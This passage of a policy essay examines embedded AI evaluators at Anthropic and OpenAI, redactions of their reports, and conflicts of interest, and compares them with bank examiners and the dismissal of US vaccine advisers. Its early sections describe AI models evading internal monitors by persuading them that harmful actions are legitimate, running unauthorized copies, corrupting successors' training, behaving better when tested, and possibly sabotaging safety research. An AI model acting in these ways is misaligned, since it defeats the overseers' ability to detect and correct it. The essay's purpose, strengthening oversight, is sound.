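The technical case for embedding evaluators is strong. Developers use new models internally, often long before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could therefore run copies of itself without permission, or corrupt its successor's training, before any pre-release test began. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested,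 and may behave better as a result. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

### Access and redaction at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access comparable to a staff member's, and that it could not veto what they published (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to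 make AI systems follow human intentions.

Anthropic withholds a few things from METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It says it withholds the design because METR also works with other developers, a leak would do serious commercial damage, and the design seldom matters to a risk assessment. It can make exceptions when the design does matter. The six METR staff work under an enforceable contract and separately from their colleagues, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other research.

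Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what a narrow study requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand that they remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has roughly the same publishing rights as the middle tier, but with employee-like access. If METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories, Anthropic decides. METR can then say publicly that it thinks the removal was unjustified, and can state how much access it had.

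Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a report, but it can remove some of the report's evidence. Readers have to rely on METR to object when Anthropic removes too much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

For its autumn assessment, METR accepted free use of the models but no payment, as usual. It can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the donors may spread the money over several years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets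 the financial part of that definition but can hardly meet the operational part while its staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, which places evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the managers who run the partnership may be more reluctant to lose Anthropic.

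### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Each assessor gets access to what its evaluation requires, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). According to its announcement, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

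Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will judge whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

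Under another rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's careless remark published as official fact. It also gives OpenAI control over the sort of information that evaluators work inside the company to get, such as a researcher's admission that a monitor often fails.

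METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he argues that the four agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

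The difference affects what evaluators are likely to find. METR's team at Anthropic can follow up on something odd it hears about in a meeting. An assessor at OpenAI has to know roughly what to look for before it asks for access, so it is least likely to find problems that nobody anticipated.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed after it talked to the company.

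Three more documents followed in the autumn, but none fully tests the terms Anthropic announced in October. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic held a veto over the first and could cut any passage. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the other two, a broader right than removing material from agreed categories.

METR published the first on 20 October. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers don't want. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a higher risk. To estimate whether models could evade its internal monitoring, Anthropic had used a benchmark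 of how well they conceal their actions. METR objected that the benchmark missed some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that models had since used such methods in real incidents.

Anthropic made no cuts to this review, and METR said discussions with the company before publication had not changed its conclusions. But Anthropic had already removed material from the public version of its own report. The private version contained examples of worrying behaviour and described how the monitoring had responded. After reading this material, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested and models were more likely than it suggested to sabotage safety research. METR recommended publishing four of the removed items.

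The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

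This is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators is useful. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than the company's own analysis supported. Nobody outside the company could have discovered that by testing the model.

### The redacted evidence

The third document, published the same day, estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. White (2026) says in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR’s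 Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic broadly agrees with these conclusions.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind these evaluators' conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

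The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was modest. METR's greater confidence comes partly from evidence the reader hasn't seen.

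The same problem affects METR's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Legislators deciding whether to slow AI development would probably care more about this forecast than about any other claim in the assessment, and it is among the hardest to verify.

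Anthropic also narrowed the investigation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know the question went unanswered. A right to publish without a veto doesn't protect against a dropped check, because METR had no finding to publish.

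On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, pointing out that giving a committee a confidential copy is different from publishing the report, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

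Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public. If METR is right about the acceleration, explaining how Anthropic achieved it could help competitors speed up too, which would add to the risk that METR was measuring. But that argument doesn't explain why a legislature, or a second evaluator bound by the same contract, couldn't read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least mean that the company no longer decides whether to disclose it.

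In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) questions whether outsiders should accept private verdicts yet. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, several weeks before the assessment appeared. She argues that the study of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. A company may report good scores on alignment benchmarks when its training has only taught the model to do well on them. An accountant can keep a client's ledgers private because other accountants agree on how to read them, but AI evaluators have no comparable agreement. Until they do, she thinks, researchers need to be able to examine and dispute the evidence itself. On that view, the redactions did more harm than they would have in a mature field.

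### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei cited banking as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in its October announcement. Regulators keep resident examiners at the largest American banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. The comparison fits well because AI companies have the same advantage, but bank examiners have far more power than METR.

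The law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove its executives. A bank can't end an examination by cancelling a contract or declare part of its business outside the scope. METR has none of these powers or protections at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

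Even with these powers, examiners have often deferred to the banks. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed officials and reported that employees were afraid to speak up, that seeking consensus weakened findings, and that supervisors deferred to the banks and so pursued problems less forcefully. One person told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulators are captured when they adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate.

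The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired more specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 and worked as a Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners then raised the deal with Goldman rather gently. Afterwards, one of them suggested reassuring Goldman that their questions weren't a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals.

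Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change that finding. The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired her for poor performance. The courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. In November 2014 the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers.

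The recordings are one side's selection from a disputed employment case, and they can't establish why the Fed dismissed Segarra. They are better evidence of how the examiners talked to the bank, and they match what Beim had heard two years before she arrived. The examiner who wanted to keep Goldman talking had legal power to demand the information and still worried about goodwill. METR's staff have only goodwill to rely on, so they have more reason to soften a question. Legal powers also don't help if supervisors fail to use them. In 2023 the Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

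One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, so the public usually learns what supervisors thought only after a bank fails. Outsiders learned within months from METR's October review that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. METR has no legal powers, so publication is its main means of influence, and every redaction weakens it. A company could bring its evaluators closer to the position of bank examiners by giving up the power to end an assessment early or change its scope, but only a legislature could give them the examiners' other powers.

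### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord extends outside checking to six companies, though with much less detail. The September text contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, agreed on a timetable. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, the target date for the board committee's review. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan notes, and carry no penalties.

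The auditor arrives in December, a month before the standards are due, and the company being audited writes those standards. The auditor could help make them stricter, but would then be in a poor position to criticise them. If the auditor instead waits and checks only whether the company follows what it has written, a company with weak standards could pass easily.

The companies also have wide discretion over what counts as an auditor. Anthropic describes the pledge as working with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which would cover anything from METR's six staff with broad access to a consultancy on a short contract. OpenAI counts all four of its November agreements towards its commitments, including the one with Goodfire. Auditors who reported to a board committee might answer to people less concerned with launch dates. But directors owe duties to shareholders, who may lose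 a lot of money if a release is delayed.

There is still a good case for starting with voluntary work. No American law will require an audit of a frontier developer before 2028, when the Illinois requirement begins, and few people have experience doing one. According to METR, voluntary three-week exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI have already found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. The published terms and disclosures also show legislators ways a company can interfere that they would have had trouble guessing, such as dropping a question halfway through.

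Gyges thinks the voluntary approach is worse than useless, because a company can point to friendly evaluators as a reason to avoid real oversight. METR's autumn reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but let METR say publicly that the company's safeguards contributed little to the low risk. But in all its autumn work, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion that the models were safe enough for the time being. No embedded evaluator has yet had to say that a model is too dangerous to release just before a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company has the most reason to look for a lenient evaluator at that point, and pollution auditors and credit raters have a discouraging record when the companies they assess also pay them.

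### A small pool of experts

Few people are qualified to assess a frontier model, and most of them learned by working at an AI company or alongside people who do. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Gyges thinks METR as a whole might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same standard applied.

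Job offers are a more direct problem. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a role, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable response once the talks had begun. But the possibility of a job may already have influenced which questions the person asked and how hard they pressed, and a colleague reviewing the written work will have trouble noticing questions that were left out.

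The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a set of conditions for independent assessments. In the checklist, it asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses job offers, recent employment and past consulting. METR could accurately answer "No" despite the talks with Anthropic. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

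Bak-Coleman gives other examples. One researcher consulted for OpenAI, is listed as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. The report's checklist does not mention the researcher's earlier job at OpenAI. These connections don't show that either person slanted a finding, and a former insider may be unusually good at spotting what a company has left out. But readers need to know about the connections to judge whether they affected the evaluations.

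Evaluators who keep shares in a former employer can still have a conflict of interest. Once Anthropic is listed on the stock market, a former employee who kept shares could gain or lose a large sum from a report on its models. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out such holdings, but conflicts through family and donors are harder to cover. In an invented example, Bak-Coleman describes a founder who gives his shares to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company, funded by the charity of one of the company's investors. No specific question on the Forum's checklist would reveal this conflict.

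A company's competitor can also own part of its evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the approach. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still holds its stake, a harsh report on OpenAI would help one of Goodfire's owners, and a favorable one might please OpenAI, which has wanted to buy Goodfire.

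Banking has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Former senior government examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and examiners generally can't own shares in the banks they examine. Regulators can maintain these rules because they train their own examiners in large numbers. AI evaluators have no such supply of replacements. Keeping people out of decisions about their former employers would be less disruptive, but it only works if an organisation has enough other qualified staff. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has few people who could take over those decisions.

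## US vaccine advisers, whose votes had automatic legal effects

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has recommended how Americans should use vaccines since 1964. Until 2025 it had most of the protections that AI evaluators lack. Its members met in public, declared their conflicts of interest and graded evidence by a published method. Taxpayers paid for the work, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act required a fair balance of views. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members at once. Within six months their replacements had voted to withdraw or soften several of the committee's recommendations.

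### How the committee worked before 2025

ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Choosing a new member used to take about two years, according to Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the dismissals. The CDC sent a call for candidates to universities, former members and 30 liaison organisations, which are mostly medical societies and take part in the committee's work without voting. Applicants submitted references and ethics forms, and a steering committee reviewed them before the health secretary appointed a member. The charter required expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and members served overlapping terms of up to four years.

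Employees of vaccine makers could not serve as advisers. A researcher who ran a clinical trial for a vaccine maker could serve, but had to declare the connection and abstain from votes on that company's vaccines.

Small work groups studied the evidence, often for months, before the full committee voted. From 2010 they used a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence. Randomised trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or small samples. The committee later added the Evidence to Recommendations framework, a set of questions about matters that a trial can't settle, such as how serious the disease is, whether people will accept the vaccine and what it costs.

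For example, ACIP considered extending the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45. Using the framework, the committee saw high costs and uneven benefits, so it chose "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and patient decide case by case, over a routine recommendation, in which doctors vaccinate by default. Anyone could watch the committee debate and vote, and the CDC posted the evidence online.

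### From a vote to free vaccines

A vote by ACIP did not itself change the law. The CDC's director could adopt, modify or reject it. But once the director adopted a recommendation, several statutes gave it force:

- Private insurers had to cover the vaccine at no charge to the patient.
- Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had to cover it too, and veterans' benefits followed the same schedule.
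- In a separate vote, ACIP set the list of vaccines that the government buys for the Vaccines for Children programme, which supplies about half of American children.

The schedule also affects who pays when a vaccine causes harm. A federal compensation scheme covers a vaccine only if the CDC recommends its category for routine use in children or pregnant women. Many state laws refer to the recommendations, and states risk losing federal money if they ignore some of them.

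The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a vaccine, but ACIP's recommendations largely decided who could get one free, so they had far more regulatory effect than ordinary advice. A CDC director could reject a new recommendation, but the statutes name ACIP as the source of the schedule, and Murphy later held that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without consulting the committee. A health secretary who wanted fewer routine vaccines therefore had a strong reason to want different advisers.

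### The dismissals and the new members

Kennedy announced the dismissals on 9 June 2025 in a Wall Street Journal article. He argued that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a "rubber stamp" for new vaccines. His department also gave a more openly political reason. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so President Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028 without removing some of them.

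Kennedy named the first new members two days later, after a search that lasted less than four months even if it began the day he took office. HHS published no notice inviting applications and ignored the committee's year-round application process. After further appointments in September, January and February, the committee had 15 members. Murphy examined the 13 whom the lawsuit challenged and found no evidence that six of them, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor, had relevant vaccine experience. Three more had some relevant experience but, in his view, too little to count as expertise. He assumed that the newest two were qualified without examining them.

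Kennedy also removed the liaison organisations from the work groups, calling them "special interest groups". The work groups lost many of the outside specialists who had helped review the evidence before a vote. In December 2025 the federal rules on advisory committees changed so that agencies no longer had to write a plan for balanced membership, although ACIP's own plan remained in force.

| Date | Change | Who made it | Position after March 2026 |
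|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CDC stopped recommending COVID vaccines in pregnancy and made them a case-by-case decision for healthy children | Kennedy, without consulting ACIP | Court declined to block Kennedy's order |
| June 2025 | No flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | New ACIP | Suspended |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccines became a case-by-case decision for adults and children | New ACIP | Suspended |
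| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccine became a case-by-case decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose at birth | New ACIP, by 8 votes to 3 | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccines cut from 17 to 11 | The CDC's acting director, without consulting ACIP | Suspended |

The new committee's evidence review deteriorated in public. Before the June vote, the CDC posted a staff review that found no link between thimerosal and developmental disorders, then took it down. The committee instead heard from a former leader of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair. In September members voted against giving young children a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, then voted to keep buying it for the Vaccines for Children programme. Several members were unsure what they were voting on, and the committee reversed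 the second vote the next day. In December a lawyer known for suing over vaccines gave a long presentation on the childhood vaccine schedule.

Some of the new members voted differently from how Kennedy's critics expected. Joseph Hibbeln, the psychiatrist, and Cody Meissner, a paediatrician with long experience of vaccines, opposed the hepatitis B change and complained in the meeting about the evidence for it. But they were outvoted, and their dissent had no legal effect.

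The CDC director's power to reject a vote should have been another check, but in August 2025 the White House fired the director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations, which Kennedy denied. His deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director, and the CDC put the September and December votes into effect. The following January, O'Neill cut the childhood schedule without consulting ACIP, even though the administration had chosen its members. He did so after President Trump ordered a fast review of other countries' schedules and the heads of three agencies with no formal role in the CDC's vaccine policy recommended the cut.

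### Were the old members compromised?

Federal investigators had raised concerns about advisers' conflicts of interest before Kennedy did. In 2000 congressional investigators criticised ACIP members' ties to companies developing vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The committee had recommended one such vaccine in 1998 and withdrew the recommendation the next year, after evidence that the vaccine could cause bowel obstruction. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that 97% of disclosure forms from CDC advisers had at least one omission. That figure covered all the agency's advisory committees and counted any missing item, so it is weak evidence of how many ACIP members had a serious conflict. But supervision did fail, since the inspector general also found that officials had not identified or resolved potential conflicts for 64% of the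 advisers.

The evidence on more recent members is much more favourable. A team led by Genevieve Kanter at the University of Southern California examined the conflicts that federal vaccine advisers declared at meetings from 2000 to 2024, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025. The share of ACIP members declaring a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most conflicts declared in the later years involved research funding. From 2016 on, fewer than 1% of the advisers declared personal income from a vaccine maker, such as consulting fees or royalties.

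The study relied on members' own declarations, so it could not detect hidden conflicts. It also could not measure subtler influences, such as a career spent among vaccine developers. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with a claim that conflicts had become bad enough to require removing everyone. A secretary worried about particular members could have published the evidence against them and replaced them individually.

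Kennedy overstated the separate charge that ACIP was a "rubber stamp" when he wrote that it had never recommended against a vaccine. In 2016 the committee advised against using the nasal flu vaccine for the coming season because it had worked poorly. ACIP approves most of what it considers, but the FDA has usually judged those vaccines safe and effective first. Nobody can tell from the approval rate whether the committee was too lenient without knowing how many weak vaccines reached it.

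The replacements also had conflicts of interest. Martin Kulldorff, the new committee's first chair, and Robert Malone, its vice chair, had both worked as paid expert witnesses in cases against the vaccine maker Merck. Rules that cover only income from manufacturers would miss people who earn money from criticising those companies.

### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025, at first over the COVID vaccine order. In November they added a claim that the new ACIP broke FACA. The government replied that the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience, but it gave the court little information about them beyond the summaries on the committee's website.

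On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the medical groups would probably win. He accepted that agencies have broad discretion over whom they appoint and that many of the new members were experts in other fields. But he reasoned that a vaccine advisory committee needed people who knew about vaccines, and that HHS had not explained why it ignored its own selection process. He suspended the appointments of all 13 challenged members, all their votes and the January schedule. This was a preliminary ruling on an incomplete record, and he did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence. He had to settle the question of irreparable harm before granting temporary relief, and he called it a close one.

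ACIP's openness helped the plaintiffs. The court got the members' credentials from the committee's public roster. The judge concluded from a published agenda and Malone's public comments that the committee was about to vote again, which supported his decision to act immediately. If the new members had met in secret, the medical groups would have had much more trouble proving their case. But the ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and it did not reinstate the people Kennedy had removed.

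The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. The Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) argued that appointing an adviser harms nobody, because a recommendation has no effect until the director adopts it. It also objected that the judge had suspended some members without finding them unqualified. With only two members left, ACIP had no quorum and could not add any newly licensed vaccine to the schedule, including an mRNA flu vaccine that the FDA's advisers were about to consider.

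The medical groups answered that the health department had itself delayed the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. The filing dates listed in Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* give them some support. The government waited 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to fast-track it.

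At a hearing in Boston on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges doubted that the suspension was lawful. David Barron, the chief judge, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third. The government's lawyer said HHS could not rebuild the committee because the courts might block any new appointees too. But Murphy had expressly left HHS free to assemble a lawful committee, and HHS had had more than six months to advertise for candidates and check their qualifications.

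No appeal ruling had been reported by early December. A separate case continues in California, where a federal judge let a coalition of states challenge the cuts to the childhood schedule, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. The states argue that the cuts could raise their healthcare costs and force them to change their laws.

### The right to replace advisers

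An elected government needs some power to replace its advisers. ACIP's recommendations direct billions of dollars of public and private spending, and nobody votes for its members. If a new president could not change a committee for most of a four-year term, people appointed by a president whom voters had rejected would keep making important choices for those voters. Newsday reports that the dismissals delighted activists in the "medical freedom" movement, which opposes vaccine requirements. They could reasonably say that Kennedy was doing what they had supported him to do.

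The Justice Department also argues that if judges examine each adviser's qualifications, any group that dislikes a committee can ask a court to remove its members. Whether or not Kennedy's own choices were good, a future secretary who wanted to dismiss advisers with real conflicts of interest could then face years of litigation.

These are good arguments for a power to appoint and remove members, but weaker ones for using it without a fair selection process. Murphy based his ruling on the choice of new members and did not dispute that Kennedy could dismiss the old ones. The government also claimed far more discretion than democratic control seems to require. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches where people would catch measles, the government's lawyer thought it could not.

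A government can also disagree with its experts without replacing them. The CDC's director could have rejected an ACIP recommendation and published the reasons, leaving voters to judge between the director and the committee. Kennedy instead replaced the committee's members, which made a change of policy look like a change in expert opinion because the new recommendations still came from a committee with ACIP's name and legal role.

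Giving a committee more power can weaken its protections. The US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations decide which preventive care insurers must cover free. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the health secretary can remove the task force's members at will and review their recommendations. The Constitution lets people with binding authority hold office on those terms only if somebody accountable supervises them. The court also noted that the task force stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, therefore asked both sides whether FACA still covered ACIP. Both accepted that it did, and the medical groups argued that ACIP remained mainly advisory because its votes need the director's approval. If Congress had removed that step, FACA,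 the law on which the plaintiffs relied, might no longer have covered ACIP.

The task force normally meets three times a year but had not met for a year when Kennedy named eight new members in September 2026, according to *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (Roy, 2026). Willie Underwood, the president of the American Medical Association, called the choices a "significant departure" from the task force's usual membership.

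Both panels' advice decides what insurers must pay for, which makes controlling their appointments especially valuable. But legal force can't be the only reason to want that control, because expert approval is useful to a government even when it has no legal effect. Kennedy has also been seeking members for a revamped National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). That committee has no comparable power over insurers. An earlier administration replaced environmental advisers whose reports triggered no payments.

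### The move to other advisers

Doctors and states soon began looking elsewhere for vaccine advice. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, recommending COVID vaccines for children under two. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that following advice outside the CDC's list could expose them to lawsuits. The Academy does take donations from vaccine makers, and FACA doesn't require it to meet in public. Doctors who switched to its schedule relied on the Academy's reputation and the quality of its evidence, with fewer formal safeguards than the old ACIP had offered.

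California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states did something similar. California also changed its insurance law to use the federal recommendations in force on 1 January 2025 as a baseline that its health department can update. By early 2026, more than half the states had stopped relying on the CDC for at least some childhood vaccines, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation.

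In September 2025 the insurers' trade association, AHIP, said that until the end of 2026 its members would keep covering every vaccine that was recommended at the start of September 2025. This prevented a sudden loss of coverage, but the promise was voluntary and temporary. State laws can't fully replace the federal rule either, because federal law stops states from regulating the plans of employers that insure their own workers, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job. States also have no control over the Vaccines for Children list. So although the rival advisers could quickly win doctors' trust, they could not take over most of ACIP's legal powers.

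Kennedy had said the dismissals would restore public confidence, but KFF's polls show that trust in the CDC fell. The share of Americans who trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines was 63% in September 2023, 57% in July 2025, soon after the dismissals, and 47% in January 2026. The polls can't isolate the effect of replacing ACIP, because trust was already falling before Kennedy acted and the later drop also followed the firing of Monarez and the change to the childhood schedule. Democrats accounted for most of the later decline. Republicans, whose distrust Kennedy might have hoped to repair, did not become noticeably more trusting.

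## US air-pollution advisers and the rules on who may serve

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common air pollutants, including ozone, lead and particles. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the science behind those limits. The EPA has to respond to the committee's advice in writing, but the advice doesn't trigger payments the way ACIP's votes on vaccines do. Three administrations in a row have remade the committee.

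### A duty to answer the advisers

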